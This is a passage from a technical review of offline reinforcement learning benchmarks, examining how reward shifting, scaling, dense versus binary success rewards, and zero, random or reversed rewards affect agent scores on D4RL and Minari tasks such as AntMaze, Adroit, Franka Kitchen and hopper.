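*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) analyses this effect. In a task that never ends, adding a constant b to every reward raises all true values by b/(1 − γ). The network's estimates still start near zero, so they shift down by the same amount relative to the true values. A positive constant therefore makes the initial estimates pessimistic. Training then raises the values of recorded actions, while those of unrecorded actions tend to stay low. If the constant is negative, the initial estimates are optimistic and unrecorded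 actions look better.

Optimism is useful online because it leads the agent to try neglected actions and learn their true values. In a small grid world where the only reward was a single point for reaching the far corner, Sun and colleagues found that subtracting a constant from the reward greatly sped up Q-learning. An offline agent cannot try the actions, so the same optimism may become the overestimation that pessimistic algorithms are designed to prevent. Subtracting 1 from every AntMaze reward puts all true values between −100 and 0, so a network whose estimates start near zero initially values every action as if it led straight to the goal.

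In their offline experiments, Sun and colleagues added constants to the rewards for CQL and for BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning, which restricts the policy to actions similar to those in the data). Positive constants improved performance and negative ones worsened it. A constant of 8 worked well in most cases, although CQL did better with 1 on the hopper medium data and with 50 on the walker medium data.

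This seems to contradict the practice of subtracting 1 in AntMaze, but the experiments were on locomotion tasks. In these tasks, an episode ends early if the hopper or walker falls, so adding 8 to each reward also raises the bonus for staying upright from 1 to 9. Some of the improvement may come from this stronger incentive. The theory does not account for this effect because it assumes that episodes do not end.

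In AntMaze, where episodes end at the goal, subtracting 1 from the reward also increases the differences between values. The gap between the values of a 300-step and a 600-step path grows from 0.047 to 4.7, which may make it easier for a network to learn. Enlarging rewards also weakens CQL's pessimism, in this case as much as dividing the penalty weight α by 100 would.

The algorithm also matters. IQL's training targets never include optimistic values for unrecorded actions, which may explain why IQL works with a shift that Sun and colleagues' results suggest avoiding. An algorithm that evaluates unrecorded actions is less protected from those values.

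### When the episode continues after arrival

In the newer AntMaze datasets in Minari, by contrast, the episode does not end when the ant reaches the goal, and the reward accumulates. Davey explains this in *Umaze*, the documentation page for the smallest of these datasets. The test environment supplied with that dataset has the same setting.

The return now measures how long the ant spends at the goal as well as whether it gets there. In a 700-step episode, an ant that arrives after 600 steps and stays earns about 100 points. An ant that arrives after 300 steps but leaves 50 steps later earns only about 50, even though it reached the goal sooner. An ant that arrives after 300 steps and stays earns about 400. D4RL's formula, with its reference values of 0 and 1, would convert that to a normalised score of 40,000.

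Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring success separately. The Farama Foundation added a success indicator to the environment's output in 2023. The version 4 environments released that September also corrected a bug in the continuing mode. The code had moved the goal before calculating the reward, so the ant received zero even when it reached the goal.

The rule also changes the effect of subtracting 1 in training. If the ant stays at the goal indefinitely, it collects a point at every later step, so reaching the goal in 300 steps is worth 4.9 under the original reward instead of 0.049. Under the shifted reward it is still worth −95.1, since every step at the goal earns zero. The shift now lowers all values by exactly 100 and no longer stretches the differences between them, which matches the case Sun and colleagues analyse.

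One Minari user has reported that IQL succeeded on Minari's umaze but failed on its medium and large mazes, even with the same settings and the same subtraction of 1 from the reward that work on D4RL's versions. The user estimated that only about 250,000 of the million recorded steps were useful, because in many episodes the ant reached the goal within 200 or 300 steps and then stood still. But regenerating the medium-play data with each episode cut off at the first success did not help, and neither did using an older version of the physics engine. The user did not identify the cause, but the failure with the shortened episodes suggests that the accumulating reward is not the only problem.

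The datasets also differ. Davey reports that more than 90 per cent of the journeys in Minari's umaze data succeed and that the rest fail when the ant flips over and cannot get up. The recorded behaviour in D4RL's umaze dataset scores only 28.8. Minari also includes the goal's position in each observation. A score on one version is therefore a poor guide to performance on the other, even if both studies report success rates.

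### Giving the agent the termination rule

Some methods receive information about the goal that others have to learn. Model-based methods, which train the policy in a learned simulator, often use the true termination rule so that simulated episodes end where real ones would.

For the hopper, this rule only specifies what counts as a fall. In AntMaze, an episode terminates only when the ant succeeds, so the rule identifies the goal. Subtracting 1 from the rule's output gives the entire reward, which is 0 if the episode has just ended and −1 otherwise. A method with access to the rule can check whether any imagined position counts as the goal, even one that isn't in the data, whereas other methods have to infer the goal from the recorded rewards.

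Ni and colleagues raise this problem about their own experiments, in which they supplied the rule. They therefore compared their AntMaze results only with those in the papers on LEQ and ADMPO, two model-based methods that also receive the rule. Even with it, their method averaged 28.9 over the six D4RL datasets and scored almost zero in the large maze, while LEQ averaged 64.9. Tuning also has a large effect. The average for another model-based method, MOBILE, is 0.0 in the LEQ paper and 28.9 in the ADMPO paper. These differences are weak evidence about the reward itself, since all the methods were trying to reach the same goals.

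### Multiplying the reward

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant preserves the ranking of policies, whether or not episodes end. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) nevertheless presents reward size as an important part of the PARS method. Because an AntMaze score is a success rate, we can directly compare agents trained on rescaled rewards, without the circularity that affects the locomotion scores.

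PARS addresses the tendency of value networks to extrapolate linearly. If the estimated value is rising at the edge of the recorded actions, it keeps rising beyond them. In the umaze-diverse data, actions average 81 per cent of the largest possible magnitude, but the actions with the highest learned values average 99 per cent.

PARS makes two changes to TD3+BC. The first is to multiply the rewards (by 100 to 10,000 in AntMaze) and add layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside the network at a fixed scale. To produce large outputs from these signals, the network has to distinguish more finely between actions. Raising the value of a recorded action then has less effect on the values of actions outside the data, which stay closer to their initial values near zero.

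The second change is a penalty on infeasible actions, which the robot could never perform. The ant's motors accept inputs between −1 and 1, and PARS trains the network to give a low value to inputs at least 1,000 times larger. It minimises

average of (Q − target)² + α · average of (Q of an infeasible action − Q_min)²

where Q_min is the lowest possible value, which is zero for AntMaze. The large distance is meant to make values decline outside the data without disturbing the estimates for feasible actions.

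The paper reports results for D4RL's six AntMaze datasets and for two from Ultra, a larger maze that other researchers added later. Of the methods in the table, MSG uses many value networks, and ReBRAC refines TD3+BC.

| Method | Six D4RL datasets | Two Ultra datasets | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 27.3 | 0.0 | 20.5 |
| CQL | 50.6 | 11.3 | 40.8 |
| IQL | 63.0 | 13.8 | 50.7 |
| MSG | 80.5 | 0.8 | 60.6 |
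| ReBRAC | 76.9 | 11.6 | 60.6 |
| PARS | 89.2 | 58.9 | 81.6 |

PARS improves on the best earlier average by 21 points, mostly because of the Ultra maze. Tuning for each dataset contributed little, since a single setting with a reward scale of 10,000 still averages 78.2. The gap between PARS and TD3+BC reflects more than reward scale. PARS also adds the penalty, layer normalisation and several value networks, and it uses a discount factor of 0.995, which raises the value of a 300-step path from 0.049 to 0.22.

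The paper's ablation varies the reward scale with and without the other components. With layer normalisation, performance rises consistently as the scale increases. The penalty also helps, though on its own it helps less at larger scales. Combining reward scaling, layer normalisation and the penalty works best. In a separate measurement on three AntMaze datasets, also with layer normalisation, raising the scale from 1 to 100 reduced the share of inactive neurons from 91–94 per cent to 54–58 per cent.

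In an experiment with IQL, multiplying the rewards by 1,000 and adding layer normalisation raised the score from 66.5 to 83.0 on umaze-diverse, from 45.4 to 60.4 on large-play and from 13.3 to 36.6 on ultra-play. Because normalisation changed along with the scale, these gains of 15 to 23 points are only a rough indication of the effect of scale. Adding the penalty as well changed each score by less than 2 points, as expected, since IQL does not evaluate unrecorded actions.

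PARS leaves AntMaze's rewards at or above zero, so its high scores show that good performance does not require subtracting 1. The paper recommends positive values because the values of unrecorded actions then start below those of recorded ones, and it suggests adjusting the rewards where penalties would make the values negative. This recommendation agrees with Sun and colleagues' analysis, although neither paper's experiments test the usual AntMaze shift directly.

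## The Adroit and Franka Kitchen rewards: distances, bonuses and completed subtasks

Like AntMaze, D4RL's Adroit hand and Franka Kitchen tasks have clear success conditions, such as whether a door is open. But D4RL scores the hand tasks with a dense reward that adds bonuses at every step, so the return depends heavily on when the hand finishes, and a hand that never finishes can still accumulate reward. The kitchen reward is closer to AntMaze's because it counts completed subtasks.

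### Four tasks for a simulated hand

Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, introduced the four Adroit tasks. In the pen task the hand's base stays still, and in the other three it sits on a movable arm, which raises the number of motors from 24 to between 26 and 30. The tasks and their success conditions are:

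- *Pen*: turn a pen in the hand until its orientation matches a target within a tolerance.
- *Door*: undo a stiff latch and swing the door until it touches the stopper at the other end.
- *Hammer*: pick up a hammer and drive a nail until its entire length is inside the board.
- *Relocate*: pick up a ball and carry it to within a small distance of a target.

Each task has a dense and a sparse reward. The Farama Foundation's *Adroit Hand* page gives the sparse reward as 10 at the goal and −0.1 at every other step.

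Rajeswaran and colleagues trained the same online algorithm with a dense reward and with a success-only reward, and measured the percentage of successful episodes. With the success-only reward, random exploration never solved the door, hammer or relocate tasks. With the dense reward, the algorithm reached 90 per cent success after the equivalent of 16 hours of robot time on door, 50 on hammer and 98 on relocate. The pen task took 96 hours with the dense reward and 322 with the success-only reward.

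The policies trained on the dense rewards behaved oddly, for example by grasping unnaturally and using the wrist strangely on the latch. The relocate policy also performed poorly when the ball's mass or size changed. Rajeswaran and colleagues attribute these problems to the difficulty of turning a person's idea of a good solution into a formula.

### The dense rewards, term by term

The Farama Foundation's *Adroit Door* page gives the door reward for one step as

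reward = −0.1 × (distance from palm to handle) − 0.1 × (door angle − open angle)² − 0.00001 × (size of the joint velocities) + bonus

The bonus is 2 when the door has opened more than 0.2 radians (11 degrees), 8 beyond 1.0 radian (57 degrees) and 10 beyond 1.35 radians (77 degrees). The documentation doesn't specify whether these bonuses add up, but D4RL's scores show that they do. *Double Check Your State Before Trusting It* (2022) lists the expert's reference return as 2,880.57, while a 200-step episode could yield no more than 2,000 if the bonus were at most 10 per step. The combined bonus must therefore be 2, 10 or 20 per step, which limits the return to 4,000.

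The penalties are tiny by comparison. In D4RL, a random policy's return on the door task is −56.51. If the open angle is 90 degrees, the penalty for a closed door is 0.25 points per step, or 49 per episode, which leaves about 7 points for the distance to the handle. A hand that goes straight to the handle and does nothing else therefore scores about a quarter of a point above random on the normalised scale.

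For the pen, the Farama Foundation's *Adroit Pen* page gives

reward = −0.1 × (distance from pen to target) + orientation match − 5 (if dropped) + bonus

The orientation match is the dot product of the two directions, which is 1 when they agree, 0 at a right angle and −1 when they are opposite. When the pen is within 7.5 centimetres of the target, the bonus is 10 for a match above 0.9 (an error below about 26 degrees) and 50 for a match above 0.95 (below about 18 degrees). If the bonuses are added together here too, the reward per step is about 61 for a well-aligned pen and less than 1 for one that is 30 degrees off.

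The documentation also describes the pen episode as ending at success. D4RL's older version cannot have worked that way, because ending at the first success would cap a 100-step episode at about 1,150 points, and Fu and colleagues report returns above 3,500. According to *AWAC* (2020), which introduced a method for agents that learn offline and then continue learning online, the original episode ended when the pen fell. Under that rule, a hand that drops the pen loses every later bonus as well as the 5 points.

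According to the Farama Foundation's *Adroit Hammer* page, the hammer reward penalises fast movement and the distances from palm to hammer, hammer to nail and nail to board. It adds 2 per step for lifting the hammer, 25 when the nail is within 2 centimetres of the board and 75 when it is within 1 centimetre. For relocate, the Farama Foundation's *Adroit Relocate* page lists a penalty for the palm's distance from the ball and a bonus of 1 per step for lifting it. Once the ball is in the air, the reward also penalises the ball's and the palm's distances from the target. It adds 10 when the ball is within 10 centimetres of the target and 20 when it is within 5. Published returns on both tasks are again higher than these rewards allow unless the bonuses are added together.

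### Sparse or dense?

Descriptions of Adroit differ on whether its rewards are sparse or dense. Fu and colleagues list sparse rewards among the benchmark's properties, and Minari's descriptions of the Farama Foundation's *Pen* and *Door* datasets do the same. But the records for individual datasets, such as the pen's *Expert* data and the door's *human v2* data, list the reward type as dense.

The published scores use the dense reward. Under the sparse variant, the return of a 200-step door episode must fall between −20 and 2,000. Fu and colleagues report returns of −61.8 for SAC trained online and 2,980.1 for an offline method trained on expert data, both outside that range. The two reference returns that D4RL uses to normalise door scores are also outside it.

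These rewards are sparse in the sense that almost all the points come at or near success, although the distance terms give the agent some information at every step. On the door task, the penalties from a whole episode of random behaviour only cancel out the reward from three steps with the door fully open.

### When return and success disagree

The door bonuses repeat at every step, so the return depends on how long the door stays open. The table applies the formula to five simple behaviours, assuming that the palm is always at the handle, the door moves instantly from closed to the stated angle, and the velocity penalty is negligible.

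| Behaviour over 200 steps | Succeeds | Dense return | Normalised score | Sparse return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the door fully after 50 steps | yes | 2,988 | 103.6 | 1,495 |
| Opens the door fully after 180 steps | yes | 356 | 14.0 | 182 |
| Holds the door at 63 degrees after 50 steps | no | 1,484 | 52.5 | −20 |
| Holds the door at 45 degrees after 50 steps | no | 278 | 11.4 | −20 |
| Never opens the door | no | −49 | 0.2 | −20 |

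The first two policies always succeed, but one scores more than seven times as much as the other. The policy that stops at 63 degrees never succeeds, yet it outscores any policy that takes longer than about 124 steps to open the door. A policy that opens the door after 50 steps in half its episodes and never in the rest also outscores the one that always succeeds but takes 180 steps, with an average of 51.9 against 14.0.

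This arithmetic shows what the reward permits, but it is not evidence that trained hands stop at 63 degrees. An agent that maximised the reward would open the door further, because the last few degrees double the reward it receives. The reward correctly ranks the best behaviour first but can misrank imperfect policies, which are the ones researchers usually compare. The sparse variant gives no credit for a half-open door but still favours speed.

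Rajeswaran and colleagues recorded the Adroit demonstrations in D4RL's *human* datasets, and all of them are successful. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) lists the average normalised return of each dataset. The table shows these returns with Fu and colleagues' behaviour cloning scores and the average demonstration length, calculated from their dataset sizes.

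| | Pen | Door | Hammer | Relocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per demonstration | 200 | 269 | 452 | 398 |
| Steps per test episode | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Average score of the human data | 202.7 | 28.4 | 23.8 | 87.2 |
| Average score of the expert data | 107.4 | 101.2 | 97.0 | 102.3 |
| Cloning trained on human data | 34.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Cloning trained on expert data | 85.1 | 34.9 | 125.6 | 101.3 |

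The door demonstrations all succeed but score only 28.4 on average, because the demonstrators took a long time to open the door. The pen demonstrations score 202.7, mainly because they last twice as long as a test episode. They earn about 31 points per step, slightly less than the 33 in the expert data.

The demonstrations show that return and success can differ widely, but not that they can rank two learning methods differently. *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (2023) found such a reversal when TriFinger, a different robot hand, pushed a cube to a target. On simulated expert data, the AWAC method had the highest average return, but another offline method, CRR (critic-regularised regression), had a higher success rate. The paper explains that it measured success only at the final step, whereas the return accumulated over the episode and gave partial credit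 for distance. Adroit's dense rewards have both features, so a similar reversal there is plausible.

### The switch to binary success

Many later papers replace the dense reward with a success signal. *AWAC* defined versions of three tasks, pen-binary, door-binary and relocate-binary, in which success earns 0 and every other step earns −1. This matches the AntMaze reward after researchers subtract 1 from it. Rajeswaran and colleagues, who introduced the tasks, had already scored policies by success and trained their own demonstration-based method on sparse rewards.

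Papers give different reasons for the choice. *RLIF* (2023), which studies agents that learn from an expert's interventions, prefers the success rate as a more informative measure of what the agent has learned. *Cal-QL* (2023) used the binary data partly to compare its results with earlier work on offline training followed by online practice. It also cut each recorded episode at the first success, which removes the long run of bonuses after the door opens.

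The success condition varies between papers. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) relabelled D4RL's data with a reward of 1 wherever the stored dense reward passed a threshold, set at 18 for relocate. Under the documented formula, a ball between 5 and 10 centimetres from its target earns at most 11 points, so this label requires the ball to be within 5 centimetres. *AWAC* counts a ball within 10 centimetres as a success.

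Papers also count successes differently. According to *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023), earlier work often counted an episode as a success if the hand solved the task at any step, while a stricter measure was the percentage of steps in which the task was solved. *RLIF* looked only at the end of the episode. A pen that spins through the target orientation for one step and keeps turning would score 100 per cent on the first measure, 1 per cent on the second and 0 on the third. The percentage-of-steps measure again mixes speed with reliability. A score of 80 on the pen task could mean that the hand succeeds after 20 steps in every episode, or after 11 steps in nine episodes out of ten.

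Both conventions remain in use. *Unleashing Flow Policies with Distributional Critics* (2025) reports normalised return on twelve Adroit datasets and success rate on AntMaze, while *ANCHOR* (2026) uses the three binary Adroit tasks. An "Adroit score" can therefore come from either kind of reward, and the two are not comparable.

### What 25 demonstrations can support

On the human data for door, hammer and relocate, most of the scores in the original D4RL paper are close to zero. CQL did best on all three, with 9.9, 4.4 and 0.2. The reward alone doesn't explain these low scores, because behaviour cloning, which doesn't use it, also scored between 0.0 and 1.5. Behaviour cloning did far better on the expert data, which contain about a million steps per task, compared with 7,000 to 11,000 in the human data.

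More data does not help much if it is the wrong kind. The *cloned* datasets for these tasks, in which half the data comes from an imitation policy, also have a million steps, but cloning still scored below 1 on all three. Rajeswaran and colleagues had found that policies cloned from the demonstrations usually failed. On the hammer task, such a policy could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it close to the nail. This progress barely raises the normalised score, because holding the hammer up for a whole episode earns 400 points, or about 3 on the normalised scale.

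The time limit may be another cause. A fully open door earns 20 points per step, so the average return of the human door data allows for about 42 such steps. If the door stayed open until the recording stopped, the average demonstrator finished at about step 227, after a 200-step test would have ended. An agent that copied this behaviour exactly would often run out of time. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* used "longhorizon" versions of the tasks to test agents trained on the human data.

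The pen task, which is an exception to the low scores, also differs in the source of its demonstrations. Rajeswaran and colleagues found human pen demonstrations hard to collect because virtual reality gave no sense of touch, so they used a trained agent instead. D4RL's "human" pen data therefore probably contain no human behaviour. This matters for experiments that compute rewards from demonstrations, because some of those experiments use Adroit.

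### Franka Kitchen: counting completed subtasks

In Franka Kitchen, the robot arm has up to 280 steps to complete a set of subtasks, such as opening the microwave. According to the Farama Foundation's *Franka Kitchen* page, the reward for each step is the number of subtasks completed in that step. By default, each subtask counts once and the episode ends when all are complete. D4RL's goals have four subtasks, so the highest return is 4 and each subtask is worth 25 normalised points.

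The original CQL score of 43.8 on the *complete* dataset therefore means that the robot completed an average of 1.75 subtasks per episode. The score does not show how often the robot completed all four. A robot would score 50 if it completed exactly two subtasks in every episode, or if it completed all four in half its episodes and none in the rest.

The four subtasks also vary. *ANCHOR* lists the microwave, kettle, light switch and sliding cabinet for the *complete* and *partial* datasets, but for *mixed* it lists a burner instead of the cabinet. Minari's *Kitchen* page gives the set with the cabinet as the goal for all three datasets.

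A subtask counts as complete when the object's joint values come within 0.3 of the goal values, which is a generous tolerance for some objects. The sliding cabinet's goal is 0.37 metres, so it counts as open after moving 7 centimetres. A kettle with the correct orientation can be almost 30 centimetres from its target position. A full score of 100 therefore does not guarantee that the objects are where they should be.

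Several things that a kitchen's owner would care about are missing from the reward:

- *Order.* The *complete* demonstrations perform the subtasks in order, and *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) describes them as sequential, but the robot earns the same points in any order.
- *Effort and speed.* The reward has no penalty for violent movement, and finishing at step 279 earns the same undiscounted return as finishing at step 100.
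- *Collisions and lasting results.* The arm can strike the furniture at no cost. Under the default settings, it also keeps the point for opening the microwave if it later knocks the door shut.

Researchers who test rewards learned from preferences on this task usually inherit the same count as their measure of success.

Minari's *Complete* record, which covers 19 demonstrations, shows that the Farama Foundation changed the default by turning off both the removal of completed subtasks and the ending of the episode when all are done. The test environment has the same settings. With removal off, a completed subtask appears to earn another point at every step while it stays complete. A robot that opened the microwave at step 100 and then did nothing would collect about 180 points, while one that completed all four subtasks at step 250 would collect about 120.

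## What agents learn when rewards are removed, randomised or reversed

Researchers can test how much a training reward contributes to an agent's score by replacing the reward and training again. They relabel every transition in a dataset with either a reward that contains no information about the task or the benchmark reward reversed. They then run the same algorithm and score the agent with the original benchmark reward. The result depends mostly on the data. On some D4RL datasets the score hardly changes, on a few it rises, and on others it collapses.

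### Replacing every reward with a constant

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained agents on 17 D4RL datasets using either the benchmark reward, zero at every step, or the dataset's average reward at every step. They were looking for datasets on which to test rewards learned from people's preferences. A dataset is useful for that purpose only if agents do badly on it without a good reward.

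The main results are for AWR (advantage-weighted regression), which imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those that led to higher returns. The table lists some of these results as raw returns. The random column appears to show the return of a policy that acts at random, since its value is the same for every dataset of a given robot.

| Dataset | Benchmark reward | Zero reward | Average reward | Random | Degradation |
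|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 1,152.1 | 963.6 | 1,192.8 | 18.3 | 0.0% |
| hopper-medium-replay | 1,045.6 | 954.6 | 1,127.4 | 18.3 | 0.0% |
| hopper-expert | 571.7 | 427.6 | 617.2 | 18.3 | 0.0% |
| halfcheetah-medium | 4,096.0 | 3,898.3 | 3,984.4 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
| halfcheetah-random | 11.0 | −48.3 | −49.4 | −285.8 | 20.0% |
| maze2d-medium | 134.6 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |
| maze2d-umaze | 104.4 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 49.5 | 87.3% |

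The last column measures how much the agent loses without the benchmark reward:

degradation = 100 × max(B − best, 0) / (B − worst)

B is the return with the benchmark reward, and "best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest of the other three returns. For maze2d-medium, the degradation is 100 × (134.6 − 44.8) / (134.6 − 30.5), or 86.3 per cent. The random policy had the highest of the other three returns there, so the agents trained on constant rewards did worse than random behaviour. For hopper-medium, training on the average reward gave a higher return than training on the benchmark reward, so the degradation is zero.

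Agents need the reward in the maze because the ball in D4RL's recorded data travels between randomly chosen locations, and nothing in its movements identifies the test goal. The hopper data, by contrast, come from policies trained to hop forward.

### How a constant reward can still be informative

AWR gives each recorded action the weight

exp((R − V) / β)

where R is the return that followed the action, V is the estimated average return from that state, and β controls how strongly the weights differ. If every reward is zero, then R and V are both zero, every weight is 1, and AWR becomes behaviour cloning. As Shin and colleagues point out, a non-zero constant can behave differently, because it favours long episodes if it is positive and short ones if it is negative.

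The average reward therefore still carries some information for the hopper, whose episodes end when it falls. Consistent with this, the average reward beat the zero reward on all five hopper datasets, but on only three of the five half-cheetah datasets, where every episode has the same length. Each result used three random seeds, so the pattern is suggestive but not conclusive.

### Limits of the constant-reward test

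A degradation of zero can mean that the reward was unnecessary or that the algorithm failed to use it. AWR did badly on expert data even with the benchmark reward. It returned 571.7 on hopper-expert and 467.8 on halfcheetah-expert, which are normalised scores of 18 and 6. These results only weakly support the paper's conclusion that agents can learn from expert data without a reward. The results for BEAR, an older offline method that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, support it better. On halfcheetah-expert, BEAR earned 11,329 with the benchmark reward, 11,269 with the average reward and 10,628 with zero reward.

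The measured degradation on a dataset can also depend on the algorithm. On halfcheetah-medium-replay, AWR's degradation was only 4.6 per cent, while CQL's return fell from 5,603 with the benchmark reward to 1,145 with the average reward and −512 with zero reward. BEAR showed no degradation on maze2d-medium, but only because it earned 18.6 with the benchmark reward, less than the random policy.

Shin and colleagues used a threshold of 20 per cent to select five datasets as suitable for testing learned rewards: the two mazes, a traffic-merging task, halfcheetah-random and kitchen-complete. An earlier version of the work, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), required more than 25 per cent. On the 2023 figures, halfcheetah-random and kitchen-complete would fall short of that threshold.

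The kitchen figures are also rounded too coarsely to check. Kitchen-complete has a listed degradation of 25 per cent, although its returns with the benchmark and zero rewards both round to 0.3. Kitchen-mixed has a listed degradation of 16.7 per cent, but the formula gives zero because the return was 0.5 with the average reward and 0.3 with the benchmark reward.

### Random and reversed rewards

In a larger and harsher test, Li and colleagues replaced the benchmark reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1 for each transition, or its negative. For the hopper, the reversed reward penalises both staying upright and moving forward.

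The study tested five algorithms: ATAC, IQL, CQL, PSPI and the decision transformer. PSPI is closely related to ATAC. The decision transformer predicts the next action from the recent history and a target return, without using pessimism. The experiments covered 15 D4RL locomotion datasets and 15 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, another benchmark. The study trained about 16,000 agents, including those for tuning, a separate safety experiment and other checks. Each D4RL score is an average over ten seeds, with 50 test episodes per seed.

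Two choices by Li and colleagues affect how to read their results. First, they tuned the strength of pessimism separately for each dataset and reward, picking the setting with the best benchmark score. Someone who had only the wrong reward could not do this, so the results show what an algorithm can achieve with a well-chosen setting. Second, before training on the wrong rewards, they deleted the transitions in which the robot falls from the hopper and walker data. As a control, they trained agents on the benchmark reward with the falls deleted.

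The table gives ATAC's normalised scores.

| Dataset | Behaviour cloning | Benchmark reward | Benchmark reward, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-random | 3.6 | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| hopper-medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| hopper-expert | 110.6 | 111.1 | 111.4 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
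| walker2d-medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 19.3 | 85.7 | 80.2 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | – | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | – | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| halfcheetah-expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | – | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On expert data, the choice of reward made almost no difference. On hopper-medium, agents trained with any of the three wrong rewards scored higher than agents trained with the benchmark reward. They also beat behaviour cloning by about 40 points, so imitation alone cannot explain the result. On the two medium-replay datasets, agents trained with the wrong rewards still beat cloning but scored well below those trained with the benchmark reward. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, they did worse than cloning.

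### What the hoppers did

Li and colleagues also report how long the robots stayed upright, so the hopper's return formula roughly splits each score into survival and distance. The figures below ignore the tiny effort penalty.

| hopper-medium | Score | Steps survived | Distance | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | 44.3 | 457 | 7.7 m | 2.1 m/s |
| Behaviour cloning | 53.3 | 541 | 9.4 m | 2.2 m/s |
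| ATAC, benchmark reward | 84.8 | 808 | 15.4 m | 2.4 m/s |
| ATAC, benchmark reward, falls deleted | 88.1 | 840 | 16.1 m | 2.4 m/s |
| ATAC, zero reward | 94.0 | 1,000 | 16.3 m | 2.0 m/s |
| ATAC, reversed reward | 91.5 | 998 | 15.7 m | 2.0 m/s |

With a wrong reward, the hopper moved at about the same speed as in the recorded data and kept going for twice as long. With the benchmark reward, it learned to move faster but fell more often, and the extra speed did not make up for the falls. Discounting may partly explain why it fell more often, since it gives little weight to a fall several seconds ahead.

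The same calculation leads to a different conclusion for hopper-random. The agent trained on the reversed reward scored 30.5, more than five times the score of the agent trained on the benchmark reward. But it survived for 959 steps and moved only about 10 centimetres, so it had learned to stand still, which scores 31.3 over a full episode. The agent trained on the benchmark reward did better by distance, travelling about 70 centimetres before it fell after 79 steps.

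PSPI's results on hopper-medium-replay show the same behaviour. Its hopper stayed up for all 1,000 steps in every test, whether trained with the benchmark reward or the reversed one. It travelled about 18 metres and scored 101.4 with the benchmark reward, but stayed in place and scored 31.0 with the reversed reward. Medium-replay data include attempts from early in training, so they presumably contain several ways of staying upright, and the reward determines which one the agent learns.

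The half-cheetah can't fall, and the halfcheetah-medium-expert dataset contains two gaits of very different speeds. With the reversed reward, ATAC, PSPI, IQL and CQL learned the slower gait and scored between 37.9 and 42.4, close to the 40.7 of the medium data alone.

### Differences between algorithms, and the deleted falls

The other algorithms responded less consistently than ATAC. These are the results for walker2d-medium:

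| Algorithm | Benchmark reward | Benchmark reward, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| PSPI | 87.7 | 85.2 | 71.2 | 72.2 | 77.5 |
| IQL | 78.4 | 39.3 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 53.3 |
| CQL | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| Decision transformer | 76.6 | – | 75.7 | 75.8 | 75.5 |

CQL's score drops from 81.4 to 2.0 when the reward is zero, but deleting the falls is enough to explain the drop, because CQL scored only 2.1 with the benchmark reward once they were gone. IQL also did worse with the benchmark reward and no falls than with any of the wrong rewards. The same pattern appears on most of the hopper and walker datasets. On hopper-expert, for example, deleting the falls cut IQL's score with the benchmark reward from 110.3 to 24.3 and CQL's from 101.2 to 0.6. ATAC and PSPI mostly scored about the same with or without the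 falls.

Li and colleagues suggest that the value estimates of IQL and CQL may become unstable without terminations. A termination fixes the value of the last step, because no reward comes after that step. Without terminations, every estimate depends on another estimate.

The half-cheetah is a cleaner test of CQL because its data contain no falls to delete. On halfcheetah-medium, CQL scored 57.2 with the benchmark reward and between 42.7 and 43.5 with the wrong rewards, close to behaviour cloning's 42.2. On halfcheetah-random, it scored 30.7 with the benchmark reward and no more than 1.0 with the wrong ones. CQL therefore does use the reward, but depends on it less than the hopper and walker results suggest.

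The decision transformer scored nearly the same with every reward on walker2d-medium, because it isn't trained to maximise return and doesn't use terminations. But on hopper-medium-replay, wrong rewards lowered its score from 84.0 to between 60.7 and 68.8.

### Why pessimism favours long episodes

Li and colleagues attribute the successes to a combination of the algorithms and the data. Pessimistic algorithms avoid actions that lead out of the data, a tendency they call a *survival instinct*, and in many datasets, behaviour that stays within the data happens to be good.

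They illustrate this with a small grid world in which an agent has 20 steps to reach a key without touching lava. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava, and −0.01 for any other step before it reaches the key. After that, it can stay there without penalty. The dataset contains 100 identical episodes in which the agent takes the best route to the key and 400 identical episodes in which it runs into the lava. An episode stops when the agent touches lava, while the successful ones run for the full 20 steps.

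Behaviour cloning copies the commonest action, walks into the lava and gets a return of −1.19. PEVI, a simple pessimistic method, gets the best possible return of 0.92, and it does so with the benchmark, zero, random and reversed rewards alike. It works backwards from the last step:

1. A successful episode lasts until the time limit, so the value after its final step is zero.
2. A failed episode stops at the lava. The data contain no further action from that square, so PEVI gives the square a value lower than any return the training reward could produce.
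3. The action that leads into the lava takes on this low value, which then spreads back to the point where the two routes divide. There, the route to the key has the higher value, although four times as many episodes took the other one.

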